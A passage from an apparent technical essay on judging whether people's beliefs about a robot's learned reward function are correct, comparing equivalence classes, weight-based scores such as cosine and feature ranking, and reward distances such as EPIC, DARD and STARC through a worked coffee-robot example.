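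The strictest of the four standards requires each trip to have the same return under both rewards. This rules out scaling and also Eli's reward, which gives −15 to a trip along A with one spill and −10 to a dry one, while the robot's gives both −12. The standard allows shaping only if the potential is zero at every starting point. Dee's potential is −6 at the start, so her reward fails. Someone who thinks the robot gains 2 points on entering the kitchen and loses 2 on leaving it would pass, as long as no trip starts or ends in the kitchen. To identify the reward this precisely, a learner needs the return of every trip, and even then learns nothing about places the robot can't reach.

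Noisy comparisons between whole trips, with a known β, come close to this standard, because they leave only one constant unknown, and it is the same for all starting points. If the trips began in different places, the comparisons would distinguish Dee's reward from the robot's. Suppose the robot's reward gives a trip from a spot 2 metres from the table a return of −9 and route A a return of −12, so it ranks the first trip higher. Dee adds 2 points to the first trip and 6 to route A, giving −7 and −6, and so ranks A higher. Comparing short clips that start and stop at different spots has the same effect.

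| Two rewards are the same if they share | Permitted differences | Unlimited data that suffice | Who is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best policies | any optimality-preserving change | demonstrations of every best action | Ana, Cleo, Dee, Eli |
| the order of all policies | scaling, shaping, redistribution | choices between gambles over trips | Ana, Dee, Eli |
| a noisy agent's choice probabilities | shaping, redistribution | demonstrations by a noisy agent with known β | Dee, Eli |
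| the return of every trip | shaping with zero potential at the start | the score of every trip | nobody |

The last column depends on treating the room as a single choice among four routes. If the robot can start anywhere, Cleo fails even the loosest standard. For example, the robot will cross a metre of rug rather than take a one-metre detour, because it loses half a point on the rug and a whole point on the detour. Cleo thinks the robot loses 2 points per metre of rug, and so would expect it to take the detour.

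Ben fails every standard, although his weights are close to the robot's. Someone who reported (1, 3, 0.5), the opposite of the robot's weights, would fail equally, because a reward is either in the class or outside it. Distances such as EPIC and STARC distinguish the two answers by replacing each reward with a canonical form (one fixed representative of its class) and measuring how far apart the representatives are.

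### Does "correct" mean "equivalent"?

These results suggest defining a belief about a robot's learned reward as correct if and only if it lies in that reward's equivalence class. The argument for this definition assumes that a reward matters only through the behaviour it produces, and that all members of a class produce the same behaviour. If both are true, Dee's report does not differ from the robot's reward in any way that matters, and a grader who marks her down is penalizing only her notation.

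Partial identifiability also supports the definition, because the robot's training data do not single out one reward in the class. If two robots learned from the same demonstrations, some detail in their learning programs could lead one to the coffee robot's reward and the other to Dee's version of it. It seems harsh to call Dee wrong over a difference that the robot's teachers did not intend and could not have detected.

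The first premise is doubtful when people use their beliefs to explain or to teach. Equivalent rewards can differ greatly as explanations. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, drew a grid of 100 squares in which reaching one corner earned 1 point and everything else earned nothing, which is easy to understand at a glance. After they added shaping based on the distance to the corner, the picture became much harder to read, although the best policies stayed the same. Teaching raises a different problem. If Dee thinks the robot rushes, she may ask an engineer to remove its progress bonus, but the robot has no such bonus. It rushes because of the penalty on distance.

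A defender of the definition can reply that good explanation relies on equivalence. Jenner and Gleave wrote a program that searches the class for the member that is easiest to read, either because few steps have any reward or because the reward changes smoothly over time, and displays it. In the grids, it recovered something close to the simple original even after they had added random shaping. They judged the results from plots and did not test them on people, and rewards learned from data often still looked noisy after the search. But a person who accurately reported such a display would be describing a function that the robot doesn't compute, so a grader who insisted on the robot's own function would mark her wrong.

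This reply works for explanation, where readability is a reason to prefer one correct answer to another. It does not work for Dee's conversation with the engineer, because anyone who wants to change particular terms of the reward has to know which terms it contains. The first premise therefore holds for people who only predict the robot's behavior or judge its results, but not for people who edit its reward.

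### Do equivalent rewards really behave alike?

The second premise is true in the environment for which the researcher computed the class, but it can fail in another. Suppose the owner buys a shaggier rug, and the coffee now spills once every five metres of rug. Eli's 5-point penalty per spill then averages 1 point per metre of rug, so his reward function scores route A at −14 and he predicts that the robot will take route B. The robot's reward function has no term for spills, so the robot still takes route A.

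Much smaller changes can do more damage. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for each dry metre of rug and takes away 905 for each metre with a spill. With spills on 10% of metres, the average is 90 − 90.5 = −0.5, the same as the robot's. With spills on 11%, it is −10.55. Skalse and colleagues proved in general that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, for any value you choose, some reward in the old class gives that action that average. Skalse and Abate showed that once the environment changes at all, the old class contains pairs of rewards as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same is true when the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

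One reply is to accept only changes that are safe in every environment, which means scaling and shaping with a fixed discount factor. Ana and Dee would still be correct, and Eli would not. However, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that shaped rewards can also stop being safe when the environment changes. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because the effect of a change in environment depends on what the bonus is attached to. Dee attaches hers to the distance the robot actually covers. If she had instead given a point for each command to advance one metre, the two bonuses would have been indistinguishable on a normal floor. On a slippery floor where each command moves the robot only half a metre, the bonus for commands would add 2 points per metre of progress and would favour slippery routes. Dee's bonus would still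 add 6 to every route.

This reply can also be too strict. Jenner and Gleave point out that people seldom need a reward to carry over to every possible environment. If the robot never leaves this room and nobody replaces the rug, Eli knows everything he needs to predict what the robot will do. A researcher who uses equivalence as the standard should say which environments it covers, because Eli's mark depends on them.

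Equivalent rewards can also lead to different behaviour in the same room if the robot plans badly. Suppose the robot looks only one metre ahead. Under its own reward, it loses a point for each metre of bare floor it crosses in any direction, so it has no reason to head for the table. Under Dee's reward, it loses nothing for a metre towards the table and 2 points for a metre away, so it would head for the table. The proof of equivalence assumed that all trips end at the same potential, but one-metre plans in different directions can end at different potentials.

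Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for programs that learn by trial and error, adding a shaping bonus causes the same updates as starting with different initial estimates of how good each action is. Shaping is therefore a kind of head start, though its size varies. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, it made a humanoid robot learn only marginally faster. The reply to this objection is to count the planner as part of what the researcher checks. Someone who holds Dee's belief and knows that the robot looks one metre ahead would still mispredict what it does, so for such a robot her belief is incorrect.

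The last objection to the second premise is that the robot may keep learning, and the next correction can make two equivalent rewards stop being equivalent. Suppose the teacher pushes the coffee robot from route A onto route B. The robot subtracts A's feature totals from B's, which gives (−3, 2, −4), and adds 0.05 times the result to its weights. They become (−1.15, −2.9, −0.7). Route B now has a return of −13.85 and A has −14.3, so the robot switches to B. Ana applies the same correction to the weights she believes in, which were equivalent to the robot's until then, and gets (−2.15, −5.9, −1.2). Under those weights A still has the higher return, −26.3 against −26.85, so she expects the robot to need another push.

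Dee correctly predicts B, because both routes make 6 metres of progress and so the correction does not change her imaginary bonus. Unlike Ana's reward, Dee's gives a noisy agent the same choice probabilities as the robot's. One reply to the objection is therefore to use choice probabilities as the standard whenever the robot is still learning. That is enough in this example because the correction changes only three weights on shared features. It may not be enough for neural networks, since two networks can compute the same function and still change differently after the same correction. A defender of the premise could go further and count the robot's behaviour after every possible correction as part of its behaviour. The premise would then hold, but the belief would have to cover the robot's learning rule as well as its reward.

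### The robot that wants nothing

The all-zero report is a problem for the looser standards. It makes every route equally good, so it passes in every room if a researcher asks only whether the robot's route is among the best under the reported reward. Skalse and Abate's definition rules it out because it compares the full sets of best actions. Route D is as good as any other under the zero reward but 8 points behind A under the robot's reward, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

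Reported weights close to zero are harder to judge. The weights (−0.001, −0.003, −0.0005) are the robot's divided by 1,000, so they rank all policies correctly. Reversing their signs changes each weight by at most 0.006 but reverses the whole ranking. A noisy agent with β = 1 would choose almost at random under either set of weights, so the standard based on choice probabilities counts both as wrong.

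Comparing full sets of best actions still fails in a room that offers no choice. If furniture blocks every route but one, every reward leads to the same policy, so any report a study participant gives would count as correct, including one that assigns zero reward everywhere or one that reverses every sign in the robot's reward.

The definition can also credit people with too much understanding when the robot has learned nothing. Suppose the robot's reward is zero everywhere, and a visitor reports only Dee's progress bonus. If every trip ends at the table, every route scores 6 under that bonus, so no route is better than any other, just as under the zero reward. The visitor's report therefore passes every standard except the one that compares returns. But she almost certainly expects the robot to go straight to the table, although it is just as likely to take route D. She has described an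 equivalent reward without working out what it implies, and a researcher would discover this only by asking her to predict a route.

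## Scoring stated features and weights

The most direct way to score the four visitors is to have them write down what they think the coffee robot's weights are and compare their numbers with the actual weights. Roboticists have long compared weights this way, usually to check whether a robot has learned a person's reward, and the same formulas can score a person's report of a robot's weights.

### Distance and angle

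The distance between two lists of weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Two user studies of robots that learn from people, *I Know What You Meant* (2020) and *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), report this distance as the robot's "error", alongside its regret.

Ben is wrong by 0.6 on one weight, so his distance is 0.60. Dee's is 1.00, because she adds a weight of 1 where the robot has none. Cleo is off by 3 on people and by 1.5 on the rug, which gives 3.35. Ana's distance is 3.20, nearly as bad as Cleo's, although her only error is to double everything. Someone who reported (0, 0, 0) would also get 3.20. Someone who knew only that all three weights are negative, and reported (−1, −1, −1), would get 2.06 and score better than Ana. Raw distance makes sense only if the researcher fixes the scale first, for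 instance by telling everyone that a metre of travel subtracts one point.

The usual remedy is to compare only the directions of the two lists. If w is the robot's list, v is the person's and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, then

cosine = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine equals the dot product that Mirenzi and Admoni take after scaling every list to length one, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for lists at right angles. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) calls this measure "alignment" and takes a value near 1 to mean that the estimate is very close to the true weights, though the two may still differ in size. For lists of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so distance and cosine rank people in the same order.

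Ana now scores 1.000, Ben 0.997, Cleo 0.976 and Dee 0.955. Dee comes last because her extra term is at right angles to the robot's weights and turns her list 17 degrees away from them. Cleo's list is only 13 degrees off, since she mostly exaggerates the weight that was already largest. Yet Dee's reward, unlike Cleo's, is equivalent to the robot's, because the extra term is potential shaping.

A high cosine can also reflect little knowledge of the reward function. The uninformed report (−1, −1, −1) scores 0.81, and the cosine can't fall below zero if a person gets all the signs right. Someone who scores 0.85 has learned little more about this robot than that it has three penalties. A study that reports cosines should also report the score of an uninformed answer.

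Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review how roboticists evaluate learned rewards and group weight error and cosine together. Both have the advantage that a person's score doesn't depend on the room the robot is in, but the drawback that they leave out the planner. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless the cosine is exactly 1, it puts no limit on the reward lost. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes the converse, that imperfectly aligned weights can still lead to the best trajectory. Researchers still use the cosine. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) acknowledges its reported drawbacks but keeps it, and adds a second measure based on how well the learned weights predict people's choices.

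### Choosing and ranking features

In a test by Sanneman and Shah, people pick features from a list and weight them. The list includes some features that the robot doesn't use. The researcher counts each chosen feature as a claim, along with each comparison, such as "people matter more than the rug". The score is the number of claims that appear in both the person's answer and the robot's reward, divided by the number that appear in either (the intersection over union). People who can't state exact weights may still do well on this test.

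*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses a version called feature ranking, which counts only the comparisons between the magnitudes of the weights. The robot's weight on people is largest in magnitude, followed by distance and then the rug, which gives three comparisons. Ana and Ben have the same three. Cleo puts the rug above distance, so only two of her comparisons match the robot's. Her answer and the robot's contain four different comparisons in total, so she scores 2/4 = 0.5.

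Dee's score depends on how the researcher treats the progress term. If the researcher assigns the robot a weight of 0 for progress, the robot's weights give six comparisons. Dee's give five, because she gives progress and distance the same magnitude. Four of the seven distinct comparisons appear in both sets, so she scores 0.57.

| Respondent | Distance | Cosine | Ranking only | Features and ranking |
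|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.20 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3.35 | 0.976 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Dee | 1.00 | 0.955 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The last column also counts the chosen features, as Sanneman and Shah do, which reverses the order of Cleo and Dee. Cleo gains because she names exactly the right three features.

Ranking three features at random scores 0.4 on average, so Cleo's ranking score of 0.5 is barely better than a guess, even though she knows that the robot gives the most weight to people. Swapping two adjacent features loses half the marks when there are three features, but would lose only about 7% with eight. Ranking scores are therefore hard to compare between robots with different numbers of features.

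A ranking also ignores how far apart the weights are. A report of (−1, −1.1, −0.9) scores 1, although it makes the three penalties almost equal. Because the comparison uses magnitudes, a report of (1, 3, 0.5) also scores 1, even though it comes from someone who thinks the robot seeks people out. The researcher could catch that mistake by comparing signed weights, with −0.5 counting as higher than −1, and the report would then score 0. But Dee's score would rise from 0.57 to 1, because she and the robot both put progress first, followed by the rug, distance and people. Researchers who report ranking scores need to specify whether they compared magnitudes or signed weights.

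### Answers in people's own words

The researcher can also skip the list and turn people's free descriptions into features and comparisons, which Sanneman and Shah score with the same formula. Suppose an onlooker says, "It keeps well away from people and otherwise goes the short way." She named two of the three features and made one of the three comparisons, so she scores 3 out of 6. She may have missed the rug, or she may have noticed the robot's slight tendency to avoid it and thought it not worth mentioning.

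*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* shows how much judgement the coding takes. Two researchers separately labelled a fifth of the 124 participants' descriptions using 18 codes. Their labels overlapped by more than 80% (again measured as intersection over union), and one researcher then labelled the rest. The researchers chose to weight four basic concepts equally, at 25% each, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors, such as the claim that the program tried to preserve its health. Changing the size of the bonuses and deductions had little effect on the comparisons between groups.

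One of the four concepts was that the program tries to maximise its score. Only 46 people mentioned it, and 36 of them had seen the bars that broke down the program's expected reward. The bars may have taught them this, and may also have prompted them to mention something that others thought too obvious to say about a game with a score on the screen. Free answers can't distinguish these explanations, but they can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to list. Eight people noticed that the program expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy, a flaw that the researchers traced to its training.

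### Units

The coffee robot's weight of −3 means that it loses 3 points for each metre it travels near a person. If an engineer records that feature in centimetres, the weight becomes −0.03. Every return and route stays the same, but the weight goes from the largest in magnitude to the smallest. Judged by the size of the weights, the claim that the robot cares most about people is therefore correct in metres but not in centimetres.

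Suppose the researcher converts the four visitors' answers to centimetres too, so that nobody's belief changes.

| Respondent | Cosine, metres | Cosine, centimetres | Ranking, metres | Ranking, centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.976 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dee | 0.955 | 0.745 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Ben's only mistake was about people, and it now has almost no effect on his score. Cleo loses marks because her mistake about the rug now outweighs what she got right.

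The problem is worse when features have different kinds of units. In Mirenzi and Admoni's table-setting task, two of each object's three features are lengths and the third is a squared length. Suppose a cup belongs 0.2 metres to the right of the plate, but someone thinks it belongs 0.2 metres to the left. In metres, the weights are proportional to (0.4, 0, 1) for the right-hand spot and (−0.4, 0, 1) for the left-hand spot, and their cosine is 0.72. In decimetres, the weights are proportional to (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 1), and their cosine is −0.88. Changing the unit therefore changes the score for the same mistake from fairly good agreement to near-total disagreement. Mirenzi and Admoni used the same features in every condition, so this doesn't invalidate their comparisons, but an alignment of 0.8 has no fixed meaning outside their task.

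One fix is to ask for trade-offs instead of weights, such as how many extra metres the robot would travel to avoid one metre near a person. The answer is 3 whatever units the engineer uses. Ana and Dee would both say 3, Ben would say 2.4 and Cleo 6. This also fixes Ana's problem with scale, and Dee's bonus drops out because a detour makes no net progress. But the method needs one feature to measure the others against, and the robot's reward must clearly depend on that feature. Anyone who misjudges that feature will get every answer wrong, including those about features they understand.

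### Features that hardly vary

Even a large weight affects the robot's choices only if the feature varies among its options. Suppose the coffee robot also loses 50 points for every stair it descends, but works in a flat without stairs. An onlooker who gives the other three weights exactly but omits the stairs gets a cosine similarity of 0.06 with the robot's weights. An onlooker who knows only the stair weight gets 0.998, but can't predict any of the robot's trips.

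The standard fix is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation across a set of trajectories. The result measures how much the feature contributes to differences in return. It doesn't depend on the feature's units, because a change of units that makes the weight 100 times smaller makes the standard deviation 100 times larger. The stairs feature doesn't vary across the trajectories, so its scaled weight is zero.

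Over routes A to D, the robot's standardised weights have magnitudes of 5.54 for distance, 4.97 for people and 0.87 for the rug. Distance is now the most important feature, mainly because of the 20-metre route D. Without D, the figures are 1.70, 4.90 and 0.94, and people are again the most important. The repair therefore makes the answer key depend on which trajectories the researcher includes, and there is no neutral set. The routes the robot takes would be a poor choice, because a robot that successfully avoids people shows no variation in how close it gets to them, and its strongest preference would seem not to matter.

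Standardising raises Dee's cosine to 1 in this room because every trip to the table makes 6 metres of progress, so her bonus has no spread. Ben scores 0.994 and Cleo 0.932. If the trips began at different distances from the table, progress would vary and Dee's score would fall again.

### Features that move together

Suppose the list of features also includes travel time, and the robot always drives at half a metre per second. Each metre then takes two seconds, so a penalty of 1 point per metre has exactly the same effect as a penalty of half a point per second. Only the combination is fixed:

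weight per metre + 2 × weight per second = −1.

A visitor who puts the whole penalty on time gets every return right, but the cosine between her weights and the robot's is 0.937, lower than Cleo's. A visitor who reports a reward of 9 points per metre and a penalty of 5 points per second also gets every return right, but his cosine is 0.007.

The robot's own weights are no more meaningful in this case. If it learned from demonstrations at constant speed, the demonstrations fixed only the combined effect of distance and time, and some detail of the learning program determined how that effect was split between the two weights. If the weights are −0.4 per metre and −0.3 per second, a ranking by magnitude puts the rug, at 0.5, above both distance and time, even though each extra metre still lowers the reward by a full point. Standardising doesn't help, because distance and time remain two separate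 entries that share one effect.

Merging time and length into a single feature, "length of the trip", solves the problem as long as they rise and fall together. It also makes the task easier for people. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. In the complex settings, explanations that used combined features were associated with a lower workload. But if the robot starts to slow down near people, a trip can take longer without covering more distance, and a merged weight can't show whether the reward depends on time or length.

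Merging features that don't vary together does more harm. Sanneman and Shah planned to define combined features in advance and fit their weights by regression, so their key would be an approximation. Suppose a researcher merges metres near a person and metres on the rug into "metres in awkward places". With the distance weight kept at −1, the weight that best fits the four returns is about −1.89. Route A then scores −17.6 and route B −10.8. A participant who learned this key perfectly would expect the robot to take B, but it takes A.

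Sanneman and colleagues tested how poor groupings affect people's understanding of rewards. Participants saw a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward, but the explanation grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some groupings kept squares with similar rewards together, and others cut the grid into strips that had little to do with reward. The researchers calculated the error in guessing a square's reward from its region, then asked participants to rank features by importance. Among the 45 people whose answers they kept, ranking scores fell as this error rose, with a rank correlation of −0.83 when the rewards were random and −0.97 when they declined smoothly from one square. A second experiment with colours found weaker correlations of −0.47 and −0.40. More detailed groupings went with a significantly higher workload on the random grid, but not on the smooth one.

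### Whose list of features

All these measures assume that the person and the robot describe behaviour with the same features. Mirenzi and Admoni list this assumption among their study's limitations, and Sanneman and Shah point out that Huang and colleagues also made it in their work on the simulated car. Researchers usually guarantee shared features by giving everyone a fixed list. Habibian and colleagues gave people the preferences and asked them only to rate each one from 1 (the robot never learned it) to 7 (it fully understood what they wanted). This avoids numerical weights, but the ratings don't show what people think the robot learned about each preference.

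A fixed list also reveals part of the answer. Someone who never noticed the rug may assume it matters because the researcher listed it. Including unused features, as Sanneman and Shah's test does, reduces the marks that such guessing earns but doesn't eliminate them. If the robot uses three of six listed features, a person who ticks all six gets half marks for selection, and one who ticks a single correct feature gets a third.

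The list also limits what people can report. If it had only the robot's three features, Dee would enter −1, −3 and −0.5 and score perfectly on every measure, and the researcher would not learn that she also believes in a progress bonus. Eli, who thinks the robot has a 5-point penalty for spills and none for the rug, could not report the spill penalty. He could enter 0 for the rug, which is what he believes about the reward, or −0.5, which is what his belief implies for the robot's routes. If the researcher adds spills to the list, his cosine is 0.53, the lowest of the five visitors, although his belief gives the correct expected return for every route in this room.

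## Distances between whole reward functions

Eli's spill penalty and Dee's progress bonus were hard to mark because the researcher had to decide which features to list. A researcher can avoid making a list by comparing the two reward functions on each transition (a state, an action and the next state). A reward function gives a number for every transition, whatever terms its owner uses to describe the function.

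Subtracting one set of numbers from the other would run into the earlier problems, because Ana doubles everything and Dee adds shaping. Correlation is unaffected by the doubling, because the Pearson correlation ρ between two lists of numbers is 1 whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Over routes A to D, the robot's returns have a correlation of 1 with Ana's and Dee's, 0.96 with Ben's and 0.51 with Cleo's.

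*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that this way of comparing returns ignores shaping only if all trips share one starting place and one ending place. If the researcher adds the trip that starts 2 metres from the table, Dee's correlation falls to 0.93, although her reward is still equivalent to the robot's. Large enough potentials at the starting points can push the correlation between any two rewards close to 1 or −1.

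### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes the shaping before it correlates anything. It replaces each reward with a canonical form. Leaving out the action to keep the notation short, the canonical form of a move from s to s' is

C(s→s') = R(s→s') + γE[R(s'→S')] − E[R(s→S')] − γE[R(S→S')].

E means an average, and S and S' are states drawn independently at random. Adding shaping with a potential Φ changes each of the four terms by the amount in the last column, where m is the average potential.

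| Term | Meaning | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| R(s→s') | reward for the move itself | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s'→S')] | average reward for moves out of s', discounted | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| − E[R(s→S')] | minus the average reward for moves out of s | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S→S')] | minus the average over all moves, discounted | γm − γ²m |

The last column adds up to zero for any potential, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same canonical form. This works only if S and S' have the same average potential, so the researcher draws them from the same distribution. The last term also cancels any constant added to every reward.

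The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of transitions and converts it into the Pearson distance, √(1−ρ)/√2. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

A robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with discount factor γ = 0.5. It earns 1 point for going from the hall to the kitchen and nothing for any other move. A visitor, Fay, believes the reward is the same plus a shaping term, with a potential of 0 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen.

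| Move | Robot | Fay | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall → hall | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| hall → kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| kitchen → hall | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
| kitchen → kitchen | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

For the first row, the robot's average reward is 0.5 for moves out of the hall and 0.25 for all moves, so the canonical value is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.375. Fay's averages are 1 and −0.25, so her canonical value is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, which is also −0.375. The Pearson distance is about 0.25 between the raw columns but 0 between the canonical forms, so Fay's belief counts as correct under EPIC.

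A researcher could instead search Fay's equivalence class for the member closest to the robot's reward. Gleave and colleagues tried this too, but the search was slow and inaccurate. For one pair of equivalent rewards, it gave a distance of 0.58 instead of 0.

EPIC also limits how badly a person with a small distance can go wrong. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by acting on the wrong reward is at most

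16K‖R‖₂D / (1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the robot's rewards, and K depends on how well the researcher's sample covers the moves that the best policies make. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16K times the size of the rewards. But the loss must shrink to zero as the distance does, and this holds in every environment whose moves the sample covers. A check on the robot's route in one room gives no such guarantee. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best path on a dry floor and different ones on a slippery floor. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

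### Which moves to sample

The researcher has to choose which moves to average and correlate over. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible moves, and they built a reward called Mirage to show why. Mirage equals the true reward of a maze everywhere except at one remote spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. When they sampled moves from a program wandering at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, because the program rarely reached that spot. When they sampled from an expert who went straight to the goal, the distance was 0.00005. A mixture of the two gave 0.397, and a program trained on Mirage did fail to reach the goal.

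Measured on the wandering sample, Mirage was closer to the true reward than a learned reward that had a distance of 0.036 and trained a nearly expert program. The learned rewards' distances varied by less than a factor of two between samples, and their ranking stayed the same. So the choice of sample matters most for a belief that is right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place, such as a visitor's belief that the coffee robot is secretly drawn to a cupboard it has never opened.

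Broad coverage also causes a problem. Because S and S' are independent, the averages include jumps between any two states, even those the robot cannot make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward's value for a home robot teleporting across a room is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, since nothing like it occurred in training. Gleave and colleagues include such moves because an impossible move may become possible when the environment changes, but a person has no better basis than a neural network for assigning a reward to a teleport.

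For example, suppose the kitchen has nowhere to park, so the robot must return to the hall on its next step. A visitor, Gus, gives the right reward for every move the robot can make, and also says that it would earn 1 point for staying in the kitchen. Even if the researcher correlates the canonical forms over only the three possible moves, Gus's EPIC distance is 0.35, because his answer about the impossible move is included in the averages for all the others.

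Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, takes a model of how the environment works and averages over states that the robot could actually reach next. Its canonical form is

R(s→s') + E[γR(s'→S'') − R(s→S') − γR(S'→S'')],

where S' is a state reachable from s, and S'' is one reachable from s'. The last term can still pair two states with no possible move between them, since S'' follows from s' and not from S'. With the robot choosing at random between staying and going, Gus's distance falls to 0.04. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than EPIC did.

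### STARC and the case against EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances whose name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. The researcher first computes a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution, the change that separates Eli's spill penalty from the robot's rug penalty. The researcher then divides each form by its size, so that scale drops out, and measures the distance between the results. One suitable canonical form is

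E[R(s→S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is the next state that the chosen action leads to and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. In the two rooms, acting at random is worth 0.8 from the hall and 0.4 from the kitchen. The canonical form is −0.4 for staying in the hall, 0.4 for going to the kitchen and 0 for going back. Fay's reward gives the same three numbers, and so does Gus's, since the formula never uses his answer about the impossible move. Both have a distance of 0. So does Eli, as long as the rug is the old one.

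Two theorems connect these distances to behaviour. Suppose a person's reported reward favours replacing one policy with another, or is indifferent between them. The replacement may still lose return under the robot's reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this loss, as a fraction of the gap in return between the robot's best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance, a property they call soundness. They also prove completeness, which means that for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind has a fractional loss of at least another constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the STARC distance is small, and a distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

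EPIC has neither property. Its bound on the loss depends on the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. For example, suppose two visitors both say the robot would earn 100 points for staying in the kitchen, which it cannot do. One says it earns a point for entering the kitchen, and the other says it loses a point. With uniform sampling over all four moves, the EPIC distance between their reward functions is 0.006. Yet the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

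EPIC isn't complete either, because it gives a positive distance to pairs such as Eli's reward and the robot's, which rank policies identically in this room. Gleave and colleagues had acknowledged that EPIC sets no lower limit on the loss, and argued that no distance could do so in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies earn the same, so no mistake about the reward causes any loss. STARC avoids this objection by fixing the environment, but the researcher then has to recompute the distance whenever the environment changes. Eli's score, for example, would rise with the shaggier rug.

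Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's canonical form may not rank policies as the original reward does, so nobody has shown that a small DARD distance limits the loss. They also measured how well each distance correlated with the loss on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the most similar way. Another STARC distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, reached 0.873.

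All STARC distances agree up to constant factors, and Skalse and Abate treat the choice among them as fairly unimportant. The choice matters more for grading people, because if one distance can be up to twice another, two visitors with similar scores may swap ranks when the researcher switches distances.

Estimating distances from samples can also introduce large errors. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself as 0.90, when the true distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but a researcher who took 0.90 at face value would conclude that a person whose belief was equivalent to the robot's reward had understood little.

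Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid. Their distance, SRRD, averages over sampled moves, as EPIC does, but adds terms so that the averages use mainly moves that occur in the sample.

Researchers have not settled on one of these distances. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC when the data include ground-truth rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead scores learned rewards by how well their ranking of trajectories agrees with the true reward's ranking.

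### Getting a whole reward function from a person

A computer can evaluate the robot's reward for any transition, but the researcher has to ask visitors for numbers to learn what they believe it is. The direct way is to show single moves and ask how many points the robot gets for each. Wulfe and colleagues note that people already label rewards step by step when they train robots. Those labels describe what the person wants, whereas a visitor would have to rate the moves as the robot does.

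The number of questions grows quickly. Nyanhongo and colleagues count at least 10,000 pairs of squares in a ten-by-ten grid, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves. At five seconds each, rating the possible moves would take about half an hour, and rating all the pairs that EPIC averages over would take 14 hours.

EPIC removes the difference if a person rates everything a point too high or uses only half the scale, but it can't recover ratings that the scale cuts off. Suppose Fay has to answer on a scale from −1 to 1 and takes the points literally. She reports 0, 1, −1 and −1 instead of 0, 2, −2 and −1, and her distance rises from 0 to 0.45.

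People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. When asked "How good is this move?", they may consider what comes next. Someone who knows the two-room robot's reward perfectly might rate each move by its reward plus the discounted value of the room it leads to. If the robot can park again and takes the best moves from then on, that person's distance is 0.31. Someone else with the same belief might rate each move by how much better or worse off it leaves the robot, which means also subtracting the value of the room it came from. The extra amount is then potential shaping, so this person's distance is 0.

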